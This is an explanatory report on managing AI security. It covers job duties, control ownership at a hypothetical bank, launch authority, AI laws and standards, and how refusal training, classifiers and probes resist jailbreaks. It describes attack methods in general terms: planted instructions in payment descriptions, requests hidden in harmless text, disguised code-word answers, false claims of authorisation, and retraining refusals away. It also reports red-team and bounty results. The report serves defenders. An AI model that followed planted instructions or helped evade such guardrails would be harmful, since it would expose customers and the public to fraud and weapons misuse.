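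Apostol Vassilev worked on both the specialist taxonomy and the presentation that predicts largely familiar controls. The two positions are consistent because the taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on AI systems to conventional catalogues. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that protecting AI takes both fields, and they leave open whether some of the work belongs to neither. Deciding what a model may output about diseases or money laundering seems to belong to neither. OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI with sixteen components, including cybersecurity, privacy, vendor risk and human control. Banks already have departments for several of these components.

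How much specialist knowledge an organisation needs depends on what it does with AI. For a bank that rents a model, ordinary security controls make up most of the work and probably prevent most of the losses. The bank still needs someone who knows which ordinary security habits are unreliable for AI, such as treating a flaw as fixed after one successful retest. A company that trains models has to build classifiers, set acceptable failure rates and protect weights, so it can hardly manage without specialists. Pritesh Parekh, security chief at the software company PagerDuty, told TechTarget that the work needs teams with expertise in both cybersecurity and machine learning.

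Most companies seem to have given the job to their existing security staff. TechTarget cites a survey by HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, of more than 400 security chiefs. In the survey, 84% managed AI security but only a third tested their AI by attacking it.

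## What is an AI security manager responsible for?

A security chief who takes on AI may give the daily work to an AI security manager, but there is no settled definition of that job. The fullest public description comes from the exam for Advanced in AI Security Management, a credential run by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. ISACA launched it in 2025 for people who already hold one of two established security qualifications. AI governance and programme management makes up 31% of the exam, AI risk management another 31%, and AI technologies and controls the remaining 38%. The first two areas, which cover policy, risk and suppliers, account for about 56 of the 90 questions.

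ISACA also lists 22 tasks for the job, in no particular order. They fit a working cycle that begins after a first step in which the organisation decides who is in charge. The table groups all 22 by stage and gives an example of what each stage might produce for the imaginary bank's assistant.

| Stage | Tasks on ISACA's list | What the bank has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agree roles and responsibilities; write AI security policies; apply ethical principles and industry frameworks; train staff and set rules for acceptable use | A document naming who decides what, and rules for staff who use outside AI tools |
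| Inventory | Identify, list and classify AI data and assets | A list of models, system prompts, tools, data sources and API keys, with an owner for each |
| Threat assessment | Take part in managing AI risk; identify threats; assess impact and legal conformity; treat risks in the data | A ranked list of ways the assistant could lose money or data, with a decision on each |
| Controls | Set security requirements for vendors; design the AI security architecture; advise on how it fits the company's other systems; design and review controls; adopt security tools; advise developers | Limits, permissions and filters in working order, and a supplier contract that covers security |
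| Testing | Design and carry out testing and vulnerability management | Measured failure rates, and a list of weaknesses with a date for dealing with each |
| Monitoring | Define and track metrics; watch for changes that call for a new risk assessment; arrange human oversight of inputs and outputs | Alerts, and regular figures on blocked messages and disputed refunds |
| Incident handling | Contain incidents and recover from them; include AI in continuity and disaster plans | A rehearsed plan, including how to serve customers without the assistant |
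| Reporting | Investigate, document and report incidents as law and contracts require | A record that managers, regulators and business partners can use |

Suppose the inventory shows that the assistant reads payment descriptions. The threat assessment then has to record that strangers can write those descriptions, somebody has to design a control, and the testers have to find out how often it fails. If the product team later lets the assistant change a customer's address, the bank has to repeat these stages, because a fraudster who can change an address can have a replacement card sent to the new one.

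ISACA wrote the list for organisations that adopt AI. No task mentions protecting model weights, and the list covers people who use a system to harm others mainly in brief references to trust and safety. Several tasks are to advise, collaborate or participate, and none gives the manager the power to approve or stop a launch.

### A job without a fixed title

The job title is still only partly established. In a blog post promoting the credential, ISACA predicted that roles such as AI Security Manager, AI Risk Officer and Chief AI Officer would probably emerge as companies' AI programmes matured. ISACA also argues that learning on the job leaves gaps, since somebody who has protected a bank's fraud detection model may be unprepared for one that generates text. That is plausible, but ISACA sells the credential it presents as the alternative, and passing a 90-question exam is weak evidence that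 somebody can secure a live system.

GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, publishes its staff handbook. The handbook page *AI Security* (2026) describes a new group whose mission is to secure the company's "AI working environment from endpoint to model", an endpoint being a device such as a laptop. In August 2026 the group had a technical lead, but its manager was still "to be determined". The page also lists the group under a product stage, so the group may build security features for GitLab's customers instead of guarding GitLab's own systems.

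Large developers give some of the same duties to people with other titles. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. The role covers more than security, since the risks include a model acting dangerously without any attacker. The officer also has authority that is missing from ISACA's list.

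Anyone comparing job advertisements should therefore check which systems the person will cover, which decisions they can make alone and which executive they will report to, and ignore the job title.

### Developers, deployers and small firms

At an AI developer, the work begins before there is a product to protect. The company has to decide which attackers it means to keep away from its model weights, because stopping a lone criminal costs far less than stopping an intelligence service that has recruited an employee. It also needs people to run its classifiers and investigate accounts, and their mistakes can affect every business that rents the model.

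A deployer's security manager works mostly through permissions, data, contracts and ordinary software. Keeping an inventory of the AI tools in use may be the hardest part. TechTarget lists unapproved AI tools among the risks that security chiefs now manage. It cites Alex Lanstein of the security company StrikeReady, who says many of these tools run through a browser or a legitimate service such as Google's, so software that looks for data leaving the company doesn't always detect them. Peter Hawes, of the security provider LevelBlue, told TechTarget that AI agents were already operating in many organisations and that security teams were largely unaware of them.

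*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, is the most useful public guide to how companies divide responsibility for AI security. It assigns duties to developers, system operators (roughly, deployers) and data custodians, who control access to data and its integrity. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer, so a bank that builds an assistant around a rented model would probably be both a developer and a system operator.

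In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve *shall* tell system operators, who *shall* tell their users. Operators *shall* test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support. Developers *should* share their own test findings and help operators evaluate changes to a model, for instance by giving them early access to a new version, but neither is required. A bank buying a model has to get either commitment into the contract if it wants it.

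A ten-person online shop with a support chatbot has no separate departments to divide the work between, so whoever looks after its computers will probably do most of the cycle alone. ETSI allows one organisation to hold several roles, and the UK government wrote a guide to its AI security code particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The guide that accompanies the European standard includes the case of a company's customer chatbot, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

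The small firm's main difficulty is getting an independent test, because the person who set up the chatbot is also likely to test it and declare it safe. Hiring an outside tester for a few days would help, but limiting what the chatbot can do would often help more. If it can answer questions only from the shop's public web pages, and ordinary software handles orders and refunds, a successful attack on the chatbot might embarrass the shop but couldn't take its money.

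### Who owns which control at the bank

Aaron Weismann, security chief at the American health system Main Line Health, told TechTarget that departments there have different concerns about the same AI system. He worries mainly about data leaking out or being poisoned. Legal and compliance staff look at regulation and permissions, data scientists at accuracy, and product staff at adoption and efficiency. Nobody in his account is mainly concerned with customers who cheat the assistant. At a technology company, that would be the job of trust-and-safety staff, who decide what users may do with a product and deal with those who break the rules. At a bank, it can go to the fraud and financial crime teams.

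TechTarget also reports that when an AI system fails or exposes data, it isn't always clear who should respond. A bank can settle much of this before launch by giving every control one owner. If a control has joint owners, each may assume the other is watching it. The table shows one workable way to assign the assistant's controls.

| Control | Owner | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit in the refund software | Fraud team | Engineers enforce it in code; the security manager checks that nothing the model writes can change it |
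| Records and tools the assistant can reach | Product owner | The custodian of each database approves access; the security manager challenges anything the assistant doesn't need |
| Treatment of text from strangers, such as payment descriptions | Security manager | Engineers build the control; the supplier trains the model to resist planted instructions |
| System prompt | Product owner | Legal staff check what it promises customers; the security manager reviews the log of changes |
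| Rules on what the assistant may say about fraud checks | Financial crime team | Legal staff check the wording; the security manager tests whether customers can get round it |
| The bank's own classifier and the score at which it blocks | Fraud team | The product owner reports how many honest customers it stops |
| The model's refusals and the classifiers on the supplier's service | Model supplier | The security manager tests them and reports failures |
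| API key and spending cap | Security manager | The supplier cancels a stolen key and enforces the cap |
| Logs of prompts, answers and tool calls | Security manager | Legal staff decide how long to keep them; the supplier discloses what it stores |
| Emergency shutdown | Security manager | The product owner keeps enough human staff available to take over |
| Decision to launch | Executive in charge of retail banking | The security manager can hold the launch until that executive rules on it |

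The third row is likely to cause the most argument. The safest treatment is to keep payment descriptions away from the model, but customers often ask about payments they don't recognise, and the description may hold the answer. The security manager might propose that the model see only the date, amount and payee, while ordinary software displays the description on the customer's screen. The product owner will reasonably object that the assistant then can't search or summarise descriptions. If they can't agree, the executive in the last row has to choose, knowing the drawbacks of each option.

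The supplier owns one row, but a customer who loses money because of a failure there will still complain to the bank. ETSI recommends that system operators get assurance that outside parties can manage the risks they are responsible for. That may be difficult, since TechTarget reports that vendors sometimes offer limited transparency. The supplier can also change the model. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it requires operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. The bank therefore needs notice of updates and someone with time to repeat the tests.

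### The power to stop a launch

Suppose the security manager finds, a week before launch, that planted text can sometimes trigger a refund. A fix would take a month, and the product owner estimates that the delay would cost the bank £300,000. The testers put the chance of a £10 million loss in the first year at 2% without the fix and 0.5% with it. Waiting would then save an expected £150,000 (1.5% of £10 million), which is less than the delay would cost. If the chance without the fix were actually 5%, waiting would save an expected £450,000, and the bank should wait.

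Nobody can measure that probability well, while the cost of a delay is easy to budget. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch date will tend to favour the lower estimate, perhaps sincerely. A security manager has the opposite incentive, because people blame security staff for breaches more often than they credit them for on-time launches. These opposing incentives are a reason to let the manager hold a launch but leave the final decision to someone more senior.

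The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025) describes a way of dividing these jobs among executives that it presumes to be adequate. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates, because they can fix them. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the risk management, including the risk assessments. A board committee oversees both, and an audit function checks that the process works. Banks have long organised lending in a similar way, separating the people who sell loans from those who check the risk.

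Developers' own arrangements vary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compared eight companies' published policies with the code. At OpenAI, the company's leaders could reject an internal advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decision. Meta left the decision to a leadership team that its policy did not identify. xAI's policy did not define how the company made deployment decisions, and the institute found no published safety framework for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison dates from November 2025 and covers what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do when a launch is at stake.

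There is a little evidence that such powers are used. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's committee had four members, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and could halt the release of a system it found unsafe. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter later testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had delayed releases. The group calls this limited evidence that the non-profit arm is trying to do its job. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release the model, and models under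 that name have since come out. Delays followed by release could mean that the committee got problems fixed or that it eventually gave way.

Commercial pressure can also change the rules that a safety officer applies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delay if its competitors can all make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

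The argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful one, but the conditions could also let every developer cite the others as a reason not to stop. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its conditions applies, and outsiders will usually know less. The Responsible Scaling Officer can still withhold approval, but the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, so a board that wants to proceed can approve a policy change instead of overruling the officer.

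A bank can reduce the pressure by agreeing, before anyone has seen the test results, what would block a launch. It might decide, for example, that the assistant will not go live if planted text triggers a refund even once in an agreed set of tests. An executive who overrides the rule should do so in writing, give a reason and set a date for the fix. This doesn't prevent a bad decision, but it makes the decision harder to deny later. In an emergency, the person on duty should be able to turn off the refund tool immediately and explain afterwards, since an hour without automatic refunds does little harm compared with an hour of fraudulent ones.

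### What law and standards require

As of December 2026, most of the new AI security laws would not bind the bank, and the one most likely to cover a company like it does not apply until December 2027.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products |
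| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force since 2 August 2025; the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Providers of those models that choose to sign | Published 10 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
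| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if they offer their models in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it or promise it in a contract | Published December 2023 |
| UK code of practice for AI cyber security | Nobody by law | Published January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that choose to adopt it or promise it in a contract | Published December 2025; national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it |

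The dates for Article 15 are new. According to Cooley, a law firm, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An assistant that answers questions and issues small refunds probably isn't high-risk, but one that decided who could have a loan would be. In that case the bank could have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, since a system operator that changes the system can count as a provider under the Act, according to ETSI.

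Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), providers must design high-risk systems for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep them at that level throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must take measures against poisoned data or components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

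Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs. This wording fits attacks by outsiders better than misuse by a system's own users, which could cause trouble for AI assistants in particular. A stranger who plants instructions in a payment description is clearly an unauthorised third party. A lawyer could argue either side about a customer who jailbreaks the assistant, because the customer has permission to use it, but not for that purpose.

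Article 55 applies to a small number of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must give each such model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", according to the text published by the consultancy activeMind.legal. They may rely on the code of practice to show that they comply until a European standard replaces it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

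A developer that signs the code must name the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including insiders, and choose protections to match. It need not protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for this judgement, but must justify them and report its reasoning to the AI Office. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 28 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only this chapter. The list does not include Meta. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and find another way to prove that it does.

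The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to implement and publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to the AI legislation database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*). The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the security of unreleased model weights among the subjects the framework must cover.

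New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not "frontier developers". The bank could therefore build its assistant on the most powerful model available without coming under the Act. The Act also concerns risks far larger than bank fraud. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Penalties for failing to report or giving inaccurate information start at $1 million and can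 reach $3 million for later violations.

Both states' laws make a developer's own promises binding but set no minimum level of security. The public can hold the developer to those promises, but its lawyers may be tempted to promise less. Federal action could still displace both laws. DWT considers them prime targets for a challenge under President Trump's executive order against state AI rules that federal agencies find too burdensome.

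The remaining rules in the table are voluntary, but a business customer can make them binding by writing them into a contract. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, with requirements for policies, assigned roles, risk assessment, internal audit and continual improvement. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for managing AI, but it doesn't measure how often a planted instruction succeeds.

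ETSI's standard is more specific about security. It grew out of the UK code, which the technology ministry, DSIT, prepared after a 2024 consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The standard's 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and its requirements include an inventory of assets, logs of what users and the system do, and plans for handling incidents and recovering from them. ETSI presents the standard as support for the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but a separate European committee is writing the standards that will underpin the Act, so following ETSI's does not prove compliance. Following it would still give the bank much of the groundwork for Article 15 if the bank later let the assistant approve overdrafts.

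## How do guardrails against dangerous requests work?

Developers decide which individual requests a model should refuse, because these laws and standards do not specify that. They set out their decisions in a written policy, then build guardrails to make their systems follow it. Staff use the policy to choose training examples, label test prompts and judge whether a refusal was an error, so a mistake in the policy affects all of that work.

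### Writing the policy

Some dangerous requests are easy to tell from harmless ones. Anthropic's announcement of a new kind of guardrail, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. In the research paper behind the announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote their policy as two lists in plain language, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

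The list of harmless content matters as much as the list of harmful content. Chemistry homework and weapons work share a vocabulary, so a classifier trained only on forbidden examples would have little basis for telling them apart. Expanding the harmless list was one of the main changes Sharma and colleagues made to reduce wrongful refusals in a later version.

Rules about hacking are harder to write, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had security specialists collect harmless requests that look like attacks, such as questions about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. When the researchers asked the Gemini 2.5 Flash model to pick out attacks, it wrongly flagged 14% of these lookalikes, compared with 0.3% of ordinary requests.

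A policy on hacking might deal with four requests like this:

| Request | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a famous breach happened | Allow | News reports and textbooks cover it, and defenders learn from it |
| Find the flaws in code the user has pasted in | Allow | Programmers need this every day, even if the code sometimes belongs to someone else |
| Break into a named company's payroll system | Refuse | There is a victim and no sign of permission |
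| Write a working attack on a known flaw, for a test the user describes as authorised | Hard case | Professional testers ask for this, and so do criminals posing as testers |

In the hard case, the policy could have the model explain the flaw and how to fix it but withhold the working attack. That would fail honest testers, who often have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. The policy could instead allow the attack only for vetted users, but someone would have to vet them. Relying on what the user claims is probably the worst choice, because in the logs that Cisco Talos collected, an unsupported claim of permission was usually enough to get the model's help.

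A policy writer can find the vague parts of a policy by having two specialists separately apply it to the same hundred borderline requests. If they disagree on twenty, a classifier trained on their labels will learn those inconsistencies along with the rules.

### Filtering the training data

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, describes five safeguards that developers use against the worst kinds of misuse. Developers filter the model's training data and train it further to, among other things, refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in use, they monitor it, partly with classifiers, and control who gets access. They also evaluate the model before release to help decide whether to release it and on what terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evidence on how well such safeguards work across real uses is limited,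 and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Most of the numbers below come from developers testing their own systems.

Developers can intervene as early as pre-training, when a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous collection of text. A jailbreak can't extract facts that the model never learned, so developers can filter dangerous material out of that text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without material related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

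Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and about 92% of documents had too few matches to need a second look. A small classifier then read the rest and separated the dangerous subjects from ordinary biology. The two steps together used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search caught, more than 8% of the total.

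The filtered models did far worse on questions about the missing subjects, and the team saw no loss of ability elsewhere. To simulate an attack, the team then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, tend to fail within a few hundred. This resistance matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can retrain.

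O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining is not many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. The researchers suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. They used an existing research collection that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and it covers only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The difficulty of finding material would offer little protection against an attacker who already has the expertise, although such a person also has less need of the model.

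Filtering a model's training data cannot stop it from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, so a model with web search could recover some of what the filter removed, though the user could also run that search without the model. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal signals, did stop the model from using the passage. But no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

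Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. Other teams found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results so far.

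Dangerous knowledge is hard to filter out of training data because much of it is also useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that data on pathogens helps models assist with vaccines, and that a model may work out a dangerous method by combining harmless facts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that filters make errors and that web text comes in many languages. Mistakes are also slow to find because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experiments on training data are expensive and slow to give results.

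*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens from the training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues discarded whole documents. It reports that a developer could train the missing knowledge back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be expensive for an adversary. If that is right, a company could filter the training data for its general model and restore the knowledge in a version for vetted biologists. By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

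### Training the model to refuse

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, usually by combining common methods, three of which the Frontier Model Forum describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. The third method replaces most of those people with an AI model that judges responses against written principles, making it practical to cover many more situations.

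Refusal training adds nothing to the cost of answering a request, and it allows more tactful responses than a classifier, which can only pass a message, stop it or send it somewhere else. A model trained to refuse can explain how a poison affects the body, decline to explain how to make it, and give a helpline number.

The weakness is that this training changes what a model tends to do but leaves its abilities in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, someone who can retrain a model may need only dozens of harmful examples to undo its refusals. Someone who can't retrain it may get around them by rewording the request or breaking it into steps. Developers can add each new trick to the training examples, but if they overdo this, the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

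### Classifiers built from written rules

A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so a developer can make it stricter without changing how the model writes. But the classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and few developers have many genuine requests for help with chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by generating the examples from their written policy.

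1. Staff write the two lists of harmful and harmless content.
2. A model without refusal training writes requests covering every item on both lists, then writes answers to them.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
5. The team adds a large pool of ordinary, harmless text and trains two classifiers, one for what goes into the protected model and one for what comes out.

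When a new threat appears, the team can add a line to the policy and generate new examples. While the protected model is writing, the output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for the full answer to be checked before they see it.

Anthropic first tested a deliberately strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on serious attempts, and none succeeded. One report seemed to show a success, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it would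 have been useless as a product.

To measure how much each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues then removed layers and reran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts, a method called ablation.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None: a model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and the input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

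The first row looks surprisingly low for a model with no protection, probably because the red teamers had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were often of little use. Refusal training did very little against these prompts. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. All these figures come from the strict prototype, so they show what the layers can do if a great many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

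For the improved version, the team expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. They then ran a new test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Of these, 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were also used. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table because the team had removed any prompt that failed against an unrestricted model, leaving only attacks that could work.

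The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was about 19 in 5,000 real conversations, too few to be statistically significant. It also depends on how much the policy covers. When the rules covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

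In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind in a five-day demo. On the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 participants who had each got past at least one question had spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the demo.

A guardrail that blocks only some answers is still a real obstacle to an attacker who needs all of them. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the best rate any red teamer achieved against the prototype. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation but call it only illustrative, because the steps would not be independent or equally hard. An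 attacker might also find some of the answers elsewhere, such as in a library.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the first generation of classifiers. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model answer in disguised language, which the output classifier could not interpret because it checked the answer without the question.

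These attacks also make the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut a Claude model's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between those two scores, because it suggests that a better attack might barely reduce the model's performance.

An exchange classifier reads the request first and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. Suppose a user and a model have agreed to call a dangerous chemical by the name of a kitchen ingredient. The answer alone reads like a recipe, but a classifier that has also read the request can identify what the word stands for. With this classifier, red teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with the system it replaced. The new system was 50% more expensive because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

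To reduce the compute needed, the team added a lighter classifier that reads every exchange first and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. If the better classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the lighter one uses a third of a unit, and a tenth of exchanges go on to the second stage, the average is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. Together with newer models and better engineering, this two-stage design cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

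In that arrangement, the lightweight classifier accounts for 77% of the compute because it reads everything. The next step was to replace it with something that uses almost no compute.

### Probes

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, then adds up the results and a constant: z = w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. A high z means the activations resemble those the model produced on harmful examples.

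The model has to compute x anyway, so the multiplication is the only extra computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

Training a probe to work while a model is still writing its answer is difficult because the labels describe complete exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same polite paragraph, and a naively trained probe would learn to give that paragraph an intermediate harm score. Cunningham and colleagues focused training on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, since otherwise one odd word could cause a whole answer to be flagged.

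In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging helps because the mistakes of the probe and the classifier tend to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

The team compared four systems. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if the attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

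| System | Cost of guarding (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

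The lower running cost is the best-supported result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, down from 23.7%.

The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports is less impressive than it first appears, because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 points of the original study. In the table, the team's own rebuilt version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third. Two of the other systems refused less often than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low. At the imaginary bank, it would mean about 25 wrongful refusals among the 50,000 harmless messages sent each day.

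The evidence on security is weaker. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the final system, and they found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If the system had been as weak as the two-stage system before it, that many attempts would have found 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. If it had been as weak as the first generation, a result this good would still have occurred about one time in eight. The team also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare. The final system is probably stronger than the first generation, but the results in the table can't establish that it is stronger than the two systems in between.

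Bounty programmes also don't attract every kind of attacker. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later used automated methods to get past such classifiers.

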